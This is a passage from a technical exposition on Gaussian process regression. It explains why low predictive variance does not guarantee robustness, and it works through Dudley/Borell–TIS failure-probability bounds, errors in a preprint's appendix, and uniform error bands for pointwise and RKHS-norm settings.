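If T is a small ball of radius r, a sample function falls furthest in the direction opposite to its own gradient and rises furthest along it, by about r‖∇f(x\*)‖ either way. As r and δ shrink together, φ₁ and φ₂ both approach

P( ‖∇f(x\*)‖ > δ/r )

For the squared-exponential kernel, the prior standard deviation of a slope is a/ℓ, which is 10 when the lengthscale is 0.1 and 0.1 when it is 10. In the two-measurement example, the slope at 0 has a standard deviation of 1.92 for both sets of labels, but its mean is 0 for labels (0, 0) and 2.76 for labels (0, 5).

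Some kernels give functions that are not differentiable, so they have no slope. According to *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026), a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν gives functions that are differentiable ⌈ν⌉ − 1 times, where ⌈ν⌉ is ν rounded up to a whole number, so functions with ν = ½ are not differentiable. For ν = ½, the prior increment variance at distance r is 2a²(1 − exp(−r/ℓ)), so the standard deviation s shrinks only as the square root of the distance. At a hundredth of a lengthscale and a = 1, s is 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the squared-exponential kernel.

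The gradient also explains why the exact measurement at x\* had so little effect. Under a stationary prior, one whose kernel depends only on the displacement between two inputs, the value and the slope at the same point are independent. The covariance between f(x) and its slope at x is the derivative of k(x, x') with respect to x, at x' = x. Because the kernel is symmetric, this is half the derivative of the variance k(x, x). A stationary prior has the same variance everywhere, so the covariance is zero. The value and the slope are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent.

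This result requires only constant variance, not full stationarity (Nazarov and Sodin, 2015, *Asymptotic laws for the spatial distribution and the number of connected components*). In terms of conditioning, fixing the value of a stationary Gaussian field at a point does not influence its first derivatives there (*Mean Euler characteristic of stationary random closed sets*, 2020). A single exact measurement at x\* therefore leaves the slope's standard deviation at a/ℓ, whatever the reading. In the example with lengthscale 0.1, an exact measurement at 0 removes all uncertainty about f(0) but lowers the increment variance at x = 0.01 by only 0.25%.

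The independence holds only at a single point. *Slepian models for Gaussian Random Landscapes* (2019) notes that a field and its derivatives are still correlated at different points, so a second measurement nearby gives information about the slope at x\*. With a squared-exponential kernel, one input dimension and a noise-free measurement at x\*, a second noise-free measurement leaves the following share of the slope's prior variance.

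| Distance of the second measurement from x\* | Remaining slope variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 lengthscales | 0.5% |
| 0.5 lengthscales | 12% |
| 1 lengthscale | 42% |
| 2 lengthscales | 93% |

In the example with lengthscale 0.1, a second reading of 0 at x = 0.01 reduces the slope's standard deviation from 10 to 0.71. The probability of a change above 0.5 at x = 0.1 falls from 0.53 to 0.29, while v(x\*) stays at zero. The textbook chapter shows the same pattern in an illustration where three widely spaced exact observations leave the derivative very uncertain, even at the observed inputs. A new observation right next to one of them removes much of the uncertainty there. The chapter also shows that measuring the derivative directly, where possible, removes the uncertainty about it entirely.

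Noise makes the second measurement much less useful. If both readings have a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the slope's standard deviation falls only from 10 to 8.2, because the gap of 0.01 is small compared with the noise in the difference between the readings.

Choosing measurements by their predictive variance won't place one at x = 0.01. Wang and colleagues discuss a common rule that picks the input expected to provide the most information about the model's parameters. With constant noise, this is the input with the largest predictive variance. The variance at x = 0.01 is only 0.010, so the rule would place the next measurement far from x\*, where it wouldn't help with the slope at x\*.

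Measuring a function at n points can reduce the uncertainty about its gradient in at most n directions. A model trained on 100 images of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the slope keeps its full prior variance in at least 684 directions. With a = 1 and ℓ = 10, the part of the gradient in those directions has a typical length of √684/10, or about 2.6. Moving a distance of 0.5 from the original image in the worst direction then changes the value of a typical sample function by about 1.3, although s(x) is at most 0.05 at any single image that close to the original. As with the tilted planes in ten dimensions, the worst direction differs from one sample function to the next.

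### What the variances do limit

Although v(x\*) alone fixes very little, the variances at x and x\* together confine s(x) to a range. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so the covariance c(x, x\*) lies between −√v(x)√v(x\*) and √v(x)√v(x\*). Substituting these extremes into the formula for s² gives

|√v(x) − √v(x\*)| ≤ s(x) ≤ √v(x) + √v(x\*)

The upper limit partly supports the idea that low variance means stability, provided that the variance is low throughout T. If √v(x) is at most 0.1 at every input in T, then s(x) is at most 0.2 at every input. The change in a sample function at any one input is then unlikely to differ much from the change in the posterior mean, although the mean itself may still be steep.

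A rapid rise in variance around x\* is a warning because it raises the lower limit on s. With lengthscale 0.1 and a measurement at x\*, √v(x) goes from 0 to 0.80 within a distance of 0.1, so s(0.1) is at least 0.80. A user who checked v only at x\* would miss this. A level variance does not show that s is small, because the lower limit is then zero and the upper limit is 2√v(x\*). In the example far from the data, the limits are 0 and 2, and the true value of s is 0.01.

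Data never increase the increment variance while the kernel parameters are fixed. Let **d**(x) = **k**(x) − **k**(x\*) be the difference between the kernel values of x and x\* with the training inputs. Substituting the posterior formulas into s² gives

s²(x) = [ k(x, x) + k(x\*, x\*) − 2k(x, x\*) ] − **d**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **d**(x)

The bracket is the prior increment variance, and the term after it is never negative. Cardelli and colleagues use this to bound posterior increments from the kernel alone. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bracket is at most a²‖x − x\*‖²/ℓ², so s(x) ≤ a‖x − x\*‖/ℓ for every data set. With a = 1 and ℓ = 10, s is at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1. If the kernel is right, a long lengthscale therefore guarantees a small s(x) at nearby inputs, but a small v(x\*) does not.

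Data can greatly reduce the variance at both inputs without reducing s². In the single-observation example with a = ℓ = 1, the measurement at 0 lowers the variance at x\* = −0.5 and at x = 0.5 from 1 to 0.221, but the increment variance between them stays at 0.787. Both inputs are equally far from 0, so **d**(x) is zero and the measurement gives no information about which value is higher.

The vector **d**(x) also governs the mean, because m(x) − m(x\*) = **d**(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a product of two vectors by their lengths, then gives

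|m(x) − m(x\*)| ≤ √( prior s²(x) − posterior s²(x) ) × √( **y**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y** )

For the labels (0, 5), the data reduce s² at x = 0.2 from 0.154 to 0.124, and the label factor is 5.05. The mean can therefore change by at most 0.87, and it changes by 0.78. Where the data barely reduce s², the mean can change much only if the label factor is large. The label factor contains the same quantity as the first term of the log marginal likelihood, and v(x\*) does not limit it.

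### Four combinations

All four combinations of high or low variance and high or low robustness occur with a squared-exponential kernel of prior variance 1 and a flat mean. The table gives the probability that f changes by more than 0.5 between x\* and x\* + 0.1.

| | Lengthscale 0.1 | Lengthscale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement at x\*, v(x\*) = 0 | 0.53 | practically 0 |
| No measurement nearby, v(x\*) = 1 | 0.57 | practically 0 |

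The measurement decides the variance, and the lengthscale decides almost everything about the robustness.

Most users hope for low variance with high robustness. The data then determine the function's value at the point, and the kernel and labels together keep the function nearly constant across T. If the kernel is right, the prediction is accurate and stable.

When variance is high and robustness is low, the function's value at x\* and its behaviour across T are both uncertain. Measurements near x\* would help with both, but their spacing must be small compared with the lengthscale.

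Variance can seem to track robustness when it is high where the mean is steep and low where the mean is flat. Cardelli and colleagues trained a GP on 128 noisy samples of a quadratic function of two inputs and compared two test points. At the origin, the mean was nearly flat and the variance was low. At (3, 3), the mean changed quickly, the variance was high, and their upper bounds on the failure probabilities were consistently larger. Because the variance and the slope were both higher at (3, 3), the comparison can't separate their effects.

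When variance and robustness are both high, the prediction is steady but has little evidence behind it. Far from the data with a lengthscale of 10, the model predicts 0 throughout T, but the true value could easily be 1.5. A test that only perturbs the input will pass because every input in T gets the same poorly supported prediction, so the predictive variance is the more useful warning here.

Low variance with low robustness is harder to notice because the error bar at x\* is small. Comparing s(x) with |m(x) − m(x\*)| distinguishes its two possible causes. If s(x) is larger, as with the single measurement and the short lengthscale, the slope is uncertain, and more measurements around x\* may show that the function is stable. If the change in the mean is larger, as with the labels (0, 5), the function is probably steep. More data would then reduce uncertainty about the slope without making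 the output less sensitive to the input.

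## Bounding the probability that the function changes near a point

The increment variance s²(x), together with the change in the mean, gives the exact probability that a sample function changes by more than δ between x\* and one other input. The failure probability φ₁ covers all inputs in T at once, so it depends on the largest fall anywhere in T:

φ₁ = P( max over x in T of [ f(x\*) − f(x) ] > δ )

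This probability is easy to compute when every sample function is a straight line, because the slope alone determines the largest fall. A sample function from an ordinary GP can bend anywhere, so the maximum is taken over infinitely many correlated values. Even checking 100 inputs requires a Gaussian integral in 100 dimensions, which has no closed form in general. Cardelli and colleagues note that the exact distribution of the maximum is known for only a few GPs, all of them functions of time. One is Brownian motion, the jittery path of a particle suspended in water. The probability that such a path rises above a given level before time t is exactly twice the probability that it is above that level at time t. The proof uses a symmetry of Brownian motion that the posterior of a trained GP lacks.

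Cardelli and colleagues therefore settle for an upper bound on φ₁, in a method they published in 2019.

### The bound step by step

The method first replaces f with the difference g(x) = f(x\*) − f(x). This difference is also a GP over T, with mean m(x\*) − m(x) and variance s²(x), and it is zero at x\*.

The second step separates the mean of g from its random part, which is g minus its mean. Let M be the largest fall in the posterior mean, the maximum of m(x\*) − m(x) over T. Wherever g exceeds δ, its random part exceeds δ − M. So φ₁ is at most the probability that the random part exceeds δ − M somewhere in T. This step loosens the bound if the mean falls most at one edge of T and the random part varies most at another.

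Next, the method needs the average size of the random part's maximum over T. Dudley's entropy integral limits this average from above. It measures the distance between two inputs by d(x, x'), the posterior standard deviation of f(x) − f(x'), so two inputs are close if the function almost certainly has nearly the same value at both. Let N(z) be the smallest number of balls of radius z, in this distance, that cover T. Then

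average maximum of the random part ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz

where z runs from 0 to half the largest distance between two inputs in T.

The square root of a logarithm appears because the maximum of many Gaussian variables grows slowly with their number. The average maximum of ten independent standard normal variables is 1.54, and for a thousand it is only 3.24. Dudley's argument approximates the function on a coarse set of inputs, then corrects the approximation on finer and finer sets. Each finer set has many more inputs, but the corrections have smaller standard deviations. The integral adds up the typical largest correction at every scale.

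Cardelli and colleagues take T to be a cube with side D in m input dimensions. They also need a constant L such that d(x, x') ≤ L‖x − x'‖ for all pairs of inputs in T. The number of balls N(z) is then at most (√m L D/z + 1)ᵐ. Putting this bound into the integral gives the entropy term H.

The last step uses the Borell–TIS (Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov) inequality. The probability that the maximum exceeds its average by more than r is at most exp(−r²/(2ξ)), where ξ is the largest value of s²(x) in T. A single Gaussian variable with variance ξ has a tail of the same form. Having infinitely many inputs raises the average of the maximum but doesn't widen its fluctuations around that average.

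Together, the four steps give

φ₁ ≤ exp( −η² / (2ξ) ), with η = δ − M − H

Here η is the tolerance δ minus both the fall in the mean, M, and the typical largest random fall, H. For example, with δ = 0.5, M = 0.1, H = 0.1 and ξ = 0.01, η is 0.3 and φ₁ is at most 0.011. If M + H is at least δ, the theorem gives no bound.

For φ₂ with a single output, M becomes the largest change in the mean in either direction, and the bound doubles. The bound is much weaker with several outputs. Cardelli and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all n outputs, and this sum can exceed δ only if at least one output changes by more than δ/n. They subtract the change in the means from δ and divide the remaining tolerance by n. In a model with ten outputs, one for each digit, each output gets a tenth of that remaining tolerance.

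M depends on the posterior mean, not on v(x\*). H and ξ depend on variances of differences, in which v(x\*) appears only together with v(x) and the covariance. If we add to each sample function its own random constant with variance 100, v(x\*) rises by 100 but M, H and ξ don't change.

Other papers use the same two inequalities for related problems. *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (2026) states them in conditional form, as a posterior requires, and allows d to be replaced by any simpler distance that is never smaller. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats a network with random weights as a GP and bounds the probability that its output reaches zero, the decision boundary, somewhere in a ball around an input. The value at the centre matters because the larger it is, the further the function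 must fall to reach zero. The proof fixes this value, then requires the mean to stay further from zero than the average maximum of the random part. This requirement plays the same role as the condition that η is positive.

### Computing M, ξ and L safely

The bound holds only if M, H and ξ are not too small. An ordinary optimiser can stop at a local maximum and return too small a value for M, so Cardelli and colleagues use limits that hold over all of T.

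For the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, xᵢ) depends on x only through q, the squared distance between x and the training input xᵢ. As a function of q, the kernel is a decaying exponential, which curves upwards. Over the range of q that occurs in T, the straight line joining the ends of the curve lies above it, and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values,

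m(x) = Σ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with weights **t** = (K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**

A lower bound on m(x) comes from using the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. This bound is a quadratic function of x with no products of different coordinates, so its exact minimum over a box can be found one coordinate at a time.

The earlier model, with lengthscale 0.5 and exact measurements of 0 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, has weights −0.69 and 5.09. For x\* = 0 and T from −0.2 to 0.2, the linear bounds show that m is at least −0.509 everywhere in T. The lower bound is lowest at x = −0.2, where m is actually −0.350. Since m(0) = 0, M lies between 0.350 and 0.509.

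Branch and bound narrows this range by splitting T and repeating the calculation on each part. In the half from 0 to 0.2, m is at least −0.057. The mean at −0.2 is lower than this, so this half needs no further splitting. In the other half, the lower limit rises to −0.388, and splitting that half raises it to −0.359. After these two splits, M is known to lie between 0.350 and 0.359.

For ξ, Cardelli and colleagues treat the kernel values between x and the training inputs as free variables constrained only by the linear bounds. This makes finding the largest s² a convex problem, which standard software can solve reliably. Some combinations of these variables correspond to no real input, so the answer may be too large but never too small. The constant L comes from the prior alone, because conditioning on data never increases the variance of a difference. The same approach works for any kernel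 that is a smooth function of one simple expression, such as a squared distance or a dot product. The paper writes the rational quadratic, linear, periodic and Matérn kernels, among others, in this form.

Most of these steps are fast compared with training the GP, which takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of training points. One pass of bounding the mean takes time proportional to n, and the problem for ξ has m + n + 1 variables. Branch and bound is the slow part, because in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Adversarial robustness guarantees for classification with Gaussian Processes* applies bounding functions with branch and bound to class probabilities, and proves that the search comes within any chosen error of the true extremes in finitely many steps, although the number of steps can be far too large for a whole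 image.

### Errors in the preprint

The preprint's appendix contains errors that matter to anyone who implements the method from it. It omits the minus sign from the exponent in the Borell–TIS inequality, which would make the bound on a probability larger than 1. The theorem in the main text has the correct sign, as does the standard statement in *Reconstruction of log-correlated fields from multiplicative chaos measures* (2024).

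The appendix also uses a variance where it needs a standard deviation, which is harder to notice because the result still looks plausible. By the triangle inequality, the largest distance d between two inputs in T is at most twice the largest distance from x\*, or 2√ξ, but the appendix has 2ξ. When ξ is small, this makes the entropy term much too small. In the earlier example with lengthscale 10 and no measurement near x\*, ξ is 0.0001. The largest distance is 0.02, but the appendix's formula gives 0.0002. The entropy term would then be 0.003, which is below the true average maximum of 0.008, so the proof would fail.

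The appendix also gives L = √2·a for the squared-exponential kernel, assuming the lengthscale ℓ is at least 0.71. The general value is a/ℓ. For ℓ = 0.1, this is 10a, about seven times as large.

The upper limit of Dudley's integral is half the largest distance in the theorem, but the full distance in the proof. Half is valid if a single ball of that radius covers T, as it does when sample functions are almost straight across T. The full distance is always valid, but it makes H larger.

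### Regression and handwritten digits

Cardelli and colleagues compared their bound with random sampling on the GP with two inputs, trained on noisy values of a quadratic function. T extended 0.1 to either side of the test point in each coordinate, and δ ranged from 0 to 0.2. The bounds were closer to the sampled probabilities at (0, 0), where the mean is nearly flat, than at (3, 3). Cardelli and colleagues attribute the larger gap at (3, 3) to the higher variance there and to the overestimates in the constants.

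Sampling on a grid can miss a failure between grid points, so the true probability lies between the sampled estimate and the bound. In this experiment it is probably much closer to the sampled estimate. If the 2,025 points form an even 45 by 45 grid over T, every input in T is within about 0.003 of a grid point, and a smooth function hardly changes over that distance unless the lengthscale is very short. Most of the gap at (3, 3) would then come from the bound being loose.

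The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The GP had a ReLU kernel, which made it equivalent to a fully connected neural network with two hidden layers of infinitely many neurons each, and was trained on 1,000 images. Branch and bound over a whole image would take too long, so Cardelli and colleagues used SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive spots in pictures, to choose up to five patches in each of three test images, 14 in all. For each patch, T contained every image that differs from the original only inside the patch, by at most 0.05 per pixel in one run and 0.15 in the other. They bounded the probability that the score of the correct class falls by more than δ.

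At a perturbation size of 0.05, most patches had similar bounds. At 0.15, the bound nearly doubled for some patches, including the fourth patch of the third image, and hardly changed for others. The ranking of the patches by bound also changed, so the patch that looks safest against small perturbations may not be safest against larger ones. The strength that SIFT assigned to a patch showed no clear relation to its robustness.

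All of these figures are upper bounds, and some of the differences between patches may come from the entropy term rather than the model. This term grows with the number of pixels that may change, so a larger patch can get a worse bound even if the model is equally stable there. Sampling could not determine the cause, because even a grid with two values per pixel has more than 33 million points for a patch of 25 pixels.

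### How loose the bound is

The preprint's abstract calls the bounds "tight", but the published abstract omits the word. Two of the earlier examples allow a direct check of tightness, because their true failure probabilities are easy to calculate. Both have prior variance 1 and a flat mean, and in both T runs from 0.1 below x\* to 0.1 above it.

In the example with lengthscale 10 and no measurement near x\*, L is 0.1 and the entropy term is 0.16. The theorem therefore gives no bound at δ = 0.1, although a fall of this size is ten standard deviations and φ₁ is about 10⁻²³. The bound drops quickly once δ is past the threshold. At δ = 0.2 it is 0.0008, which would be small enough for most users, although the true probability is below 10⁻⁸⁸.

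The bound is worse in the example with lengthscale 0.1 and an exact measurement at x\*. The entropy term there is 11.7, so there is no bound for smaller δ. Only about 0.016% of sample functions fail at δ = 3, and the true probability of failure is about 10⁻⁴⁸ where the bound begins to apply. Continuing the integral to the full distance, as the proof does, raises the thresholds in the two examples to 0.27 and 20.

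Most of the slack comes from Dudley's integral. In the long-lengthscale example, sample functions are almost straight lines across T, and their largest fall averages 0.008, a twentieth of the entropy term. The ratio stays the same in higher dimensions if the functions are nearly linear, with independent slopes of equal variance. The entropy term is then about 8.1 m L D, and the average largest fall is about 0.40 m L D. For 25 pixels that may each change by 0.15 in either direction, with L = 0.1, these formulas give 6.1 and 0.30.

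Constant factors don't matter in much of the theory that relies on these inequalities. For example, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same pair to show that a learning system's regret, its total shortfall against the best possible behaviour, grows more slowly than time, a result that depends only on the rate of growth. In a robustness guarantee, however, a factor of 20 in H can decide whether there is a bound at all.

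### Tighter bounds from samples and grids

Sampling alone can't replace the bound when the acceptable failure probability is very small. If none of 10,000 sample functions fails on the grid, the failure probability on the grid is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. Confirming a probability of 10⁻²³ this way would take more than 10²³ samples.

The average of the maximum is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare failure, and the Borell–TIS inequality needs only the average. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this to a control problem. They draw 1,000 functions from the posterior, compute the maximum of each on a grid, and use the mean of these maxima in place of Dudley's integral. In the long-lengthscale example, replacing 0.16 with the true average of 0.008 gives a bound of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at δ = 0.1,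 where previously there was no bound.

The bound is still somewhat loose, because the Borell–TIS inequality allows for larger fluctuations of the maximum than usually occur. Oh and colleagues wanted a band around the posterior mean that contains the whole function with a chosen probability. For a target of 50%, the band from Borell–TIS contained 99.7% of the sample functions. The maximum here was the largest deviation from the mean, measured in posterior standard deviations. Its standard deviation across sample functions was only 0.32, while the inequality allows for 1.

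Their alternative, which doesn't use the inequality, is to sort the 1,000 sampled maxima and, for a target of 90%, take the 901st smallest as the limit. A new function from the same posterior stays below this limit on the grid with probability at least 90%, where the probability is over both the samples and the new function. In their test, the average coverage was within 0.001 of every target, from 50% to 99.9%. With 1,000 samples, though, the method can't certify a failure probability below about 0.001.

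Both calculations take the maximum over a grid, which can't exceed the maximum over the whole region. Oh and colleagues state that the sorted limit holds only on the grid. Their Borell–TIS theorem covers the continuous region but requires the true average of the maximum, and a grid estimate of this average tends to be slightly low. The difference is small for smooth functions and a fine grid, but a formal guarantee needs a limit on it.

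In one dimension, the 2019 bound can supply this limit. The method divides T into small cells. If a function falls by more than δ somewhere, it must either fall by most of δ between x\* and the centre of some cell, or fall by the rest inside that cell. The mean and s(x) give the exact probability of the first event at each centre. The Dudley and Borell–TIS bound limits the probability of the second, and its entropy terms are small because the cells are small. Adding the probabilities and bounds over all cells gives an upper bound on φ₁ without sampling.

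The following table uses 100 cells for the long-lengthscale example and reserves 0.01 of the tolerance for movement inside them. For the short-lengthscale example, it uses 200 cells and reserves 0.2.

| | Lengthscale 10, δ = 0.1 | Lengthscale 0.1, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True φ₁ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00016 |
| 2019 bound on all of T | no bound | no bound |
| Borell–TIS with the true average maximum | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.01 |
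| 2019 bound inside small cells | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.004 |

The cells work well here because there is only one input. With 100 cells along each axis, two inputs need 10,000 cells and a patch of 25 pixels needs 10⁵⁰. Estimating the average maximum by sampling avoids the large constant in Dudley's bound, but the grid it uses also becomes too large in high dimensions. For images, a rigorous bound that is close to the true probability therefore has to use structure in the kernel or the data, such as a posterior in which only a few directions are uncertain.

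## Turning pointwise variances into a guarantee over a whole set

Cardelli and colleagues bound the failure probability through differences between function values. Engineers who design controllers or search algorithms often start from the predictive variance instead. They widen the error bar at each input until the whole function lies inside the resulting band with high probability:

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β√v(x) for all x in the set at once

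The multiplier β is the same at every input. (Some papers write β for its square, so anyone comparing published values should check which one a paper uses.)

### Why 1.96 is not enough

At one input, 95% of the sample functions lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. At 100 inputs with independent values, only 0.6% of the functions would stay that close at all of them. The union bound gives a multiplier β that is safe whatever the correlations are, by dividing the allowed probability of a miss among the inputs. To keep the total at most 5% over 100 inputs, each input may miss with probability 0.05%, which requires β = 3.48.

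| Number of inputs | β for 95% at all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 3.48 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 |

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) derives the formula β = √(2 ln(n/ε)) for n inputs and a total failure probability ε. It is slightly cautious, giving 3.90 for 100 inputs and ε = 0.05. The paper's algorithm, GP-UCB, looks for the maximum of an unknown function by repeatedly measuring the input where the upper edge of the band is highest. The band changes after every measurement, so ε has to cover all rounds as well as all inputs. The paper allots round t a share of 6ε/(π²t²), and these shares add up to ε over infinitely many rounds.

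The union bound ignores correlations, so it gives a larger β than necessary when inputs are close together. For 100 inputs that are far from the data and within a hundredth of a lengthscale of each other, a β barely above 1.96 would be enough.

### From a grid to every input

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the union bound can only cover a finite grid. Extending the band to the inputs between grid points requires a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function never changes by more than L times the distance moved.

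Srinivas and colleagues need the band only at the inputs their algorithm measures and on a grid that becomes finer each round. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, extend it to every input. Suppose every x lies within a distance ρ of some grid point. Between x and that grid point, f changes by at most L_f ρ and the posterior mean by at most L_m ρ, where L_f and L_m are their Lipschitz constants. The standard deviation √v changes by at most some amount ω, which shrinks with √ρ. With probability at least 1 − ε,

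|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β√v(x) + Δ for all x, with Δ = (L_f + L_m)ρ + βω

The kernel and the data determine L_m and ω. If L_f is unknown, it can be derived from the GP, because the slope of a sample function is itself a GP. Lederer and colleagues bound the maximum slope with an entropy integral and the Borell–TIS inequality. They criticise earlier work for using only the slope of the posterior mean, since sample functions are usually steeper than their mean.

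For the single-observation example (a = ℓ = 1, an exact reading of 1.5 at x = 0) on the interval from 0 to 1, their formula gives a slope bound of L_f = 37, which holds with probability 97.5%. This bound is very cautious, since at most 2.5% of sample functions from the prior have a slope steeper than 2.7 anywhere in the interval, but a finer grid can offset the excess. The table includes another 2.5% chance of failure for the grid, so the band holds with probability 95% overall.

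| Distance ρ to the nearest grid point | β | Extra width Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.08 | 1.02 |
| 0.0001 | 5.08 | 0.083 |
| 0.000001 | 5.92 | 0.009 |

Making the grid 10,000 times finer removes almost all of Δ and increases β by less than 50%. Nobody has to evaluate the model on the grid, because only the number of grid points appears in the formula.

With many inputs, β itself becomes the problem. Covering a unit cube in 784 dimensions to within 0.01 takes so many grid points that β is about 107. With a prior variance of 1, such a band is useless unless the data have reduced v(x) enormously. (Lederer and colleagues give (1 + r/ρ)ᵈ as an upper limit on the number of points needed for a cube of side r in d dimensions. For 13 or more dimensions and a fine grid, that many balls have less total volume than the cube, so the limit is wrong. The figure of 107 uses a corrected limit, with √d·r/(2ρ)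 in place of r/ρ.)

### A fixed function with a bounded norm

All these results assume that the true function is a sample from the GP. Many engineers prefer to treat the function as fixed and unknown, with only the measurement noise random. They then need another limit on how much the function can vary, usually a bound on a norm defined by the kernel.

Take a function built from n kernel bumps, g(x) = Σ wᵢ k(x, zᵢ), with centres zᵢ and weights wᵢ. Its norm ‖g‖ is defined by

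‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The kernel's function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, contains all such sums and their limits. In this space the value g(x) equals the inner product of g with the bump k(x, ·) centred at x. A difference between two values is therefore an inner product with a difference between two bumps, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|g(x) − g(x\*)| ≤ ‖g‖ √( k(x, x) + k(x\*, x\*) − 2k(x, x\*) )

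Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) use this inequality in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* to explain why the norm measures smoothness. The square root in the inequality is the prior standard deviation of f(x) − f(x\*). Under a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and prior variance 1, a function that rises by one unit within a distance of 0.1 must have a norm of at least 10.

The posterior mean is a sum of kernel bumps centred at the training inputs, so the inequality applies to it:

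|m(x) − m(x\*)| ≤ ‖m‖ √( k(x, x) + k(x\*, x\*) − 2k(x, x\*) )

In the earlier example with lengthscale 0.5 and exact labels 0 and 5 at x = 0 and x = 1, ‖m‖ is 5.05. The mean can therefore change by at most 5.05 × 0.392 = 1.98 between x = 0 and x = 0.2. This limit is looser than the earlier one of 0.87.

The norm is more useful for the true function. If ‖f‖ is at most B and the kernel is squared-exponential with prior variance 1, then f changes by at most B‖x − x\*‖/ℓ. With B = 5 and ℓ = 10, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.05. This robustness guarantee is deterministic, requires no measurements, and does not depend on the predictive variance.

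The guarantee for functions with norm up to B requires knowing B. B can't be derived from the GP because, as Srinivas and colleagues note, a function drawn from the GP has infinite norm with probability one. Such draws are rougher than the functions in the kernel's space, so a guarantee for typical draws neither implies nor follows from a guarantee for every function with norm up to B.

### Finding β for a fixed function

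Without noise, β equals B, so the error |f(x) − m(x)| is at most B√v(x) at every x, with certainty. Noise adds a second term to β, and most progress since 2009 has been in shrinking this term.

Srinivas and colleagues gave β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/ε)) after t rounds. Here γ is the maximum information gain, which describes how much the measurements could reveal about f. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ²) over all ways of placing them. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced β to B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/ε))), where R limits the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. With B = R = 1, γ = 5, t = 100 and ε = 0.05, the older formula gives about 810 and the newer one 5.2.

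The information gain is hard to compute for a particular problem, so control engineers have often just picked a constant β. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, object that this gives up every theoretical guarantee. They replace γ with a quantity computed from the inputs actually measured:

β = B + R √( ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln ε )

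where λ is the noise variance set in the model and λ̄ is the larger of λ and 1. They tested the formula on 50 functions, fitting each one 10,000 times to 50 noisy readings. With a squared-exponential kernel, β averaged 4.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.88 for ε = 0.0001. The band contained the whole function every time, even when the theorem allowed it to fail in a tenth of cases.

As printed, though, the theorem is wrong for small λ. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, B is 1, and the model gets one reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, with λ correctly set to the noise variance, 0.01. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives β = 1.26 and a band of ±0.125 at the measured input. The error there has a standard deviation of 0.099, so it stays inside the band only 79% of the time. Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 bound avoids the problem by replacing R with R/√λ and the theorem's determinant term with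 ln det(I + K/λ), which gives β = 4.26 in this example.

The best recent bounds don't multiply all of √v(x) by the same number. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, m(x) = **h**(x)ᵀ**y**, so noise in the labels contributes σ²‖**h**(x)‖² to its variance. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, subtract this part from v(x) and multiply only the remainder, which reflects poor coverage by the data, by B:

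|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B √( v(x) − σ²‖**h**(x)‖² ) + noise term

The noise term is a multiple of σ‖**h**(x)‖ plus a small correction for the grid. For example, with a = ℓ = 1 and one reading at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1, v(0) is 0.091, of which noise contributes 0.083. At x = 2, v is 0.983, of which noise contributes only 0.0015. With B = 5, multiplying √v(0) by B gives 1.51, while multiplying only the square root of the coverage part by B gives 0.45. The noise term must still be added to the 0.45, but its multiplier no longer depends on B.

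Teutsch and colleagues compared the total widths of several bands in one, two and three dimensions, with up to 1,000 measurements. Their own band was narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. Another bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% narrower than theirs when there were few measurements, but its multiplier grows with the square root of the number of measurements, and it soon became wider. Teutsch and colleagues' method also covers correlated noise and noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

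*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) gives a tight bound for functions with several outputs. The bound holds with certainty if the noise never exceeds a known limit. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses chaining, the coarse-to-fine argument behind Dudley's integral.

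### What a band implies about robustness

If the band holds throughout T, each function value lies within β√v of its mean. Two values can then differ by at most

|f(x) − f(x\*)| ≤ |m(x) − m(x\*)| + β( √v(x) + √v(x\*) )

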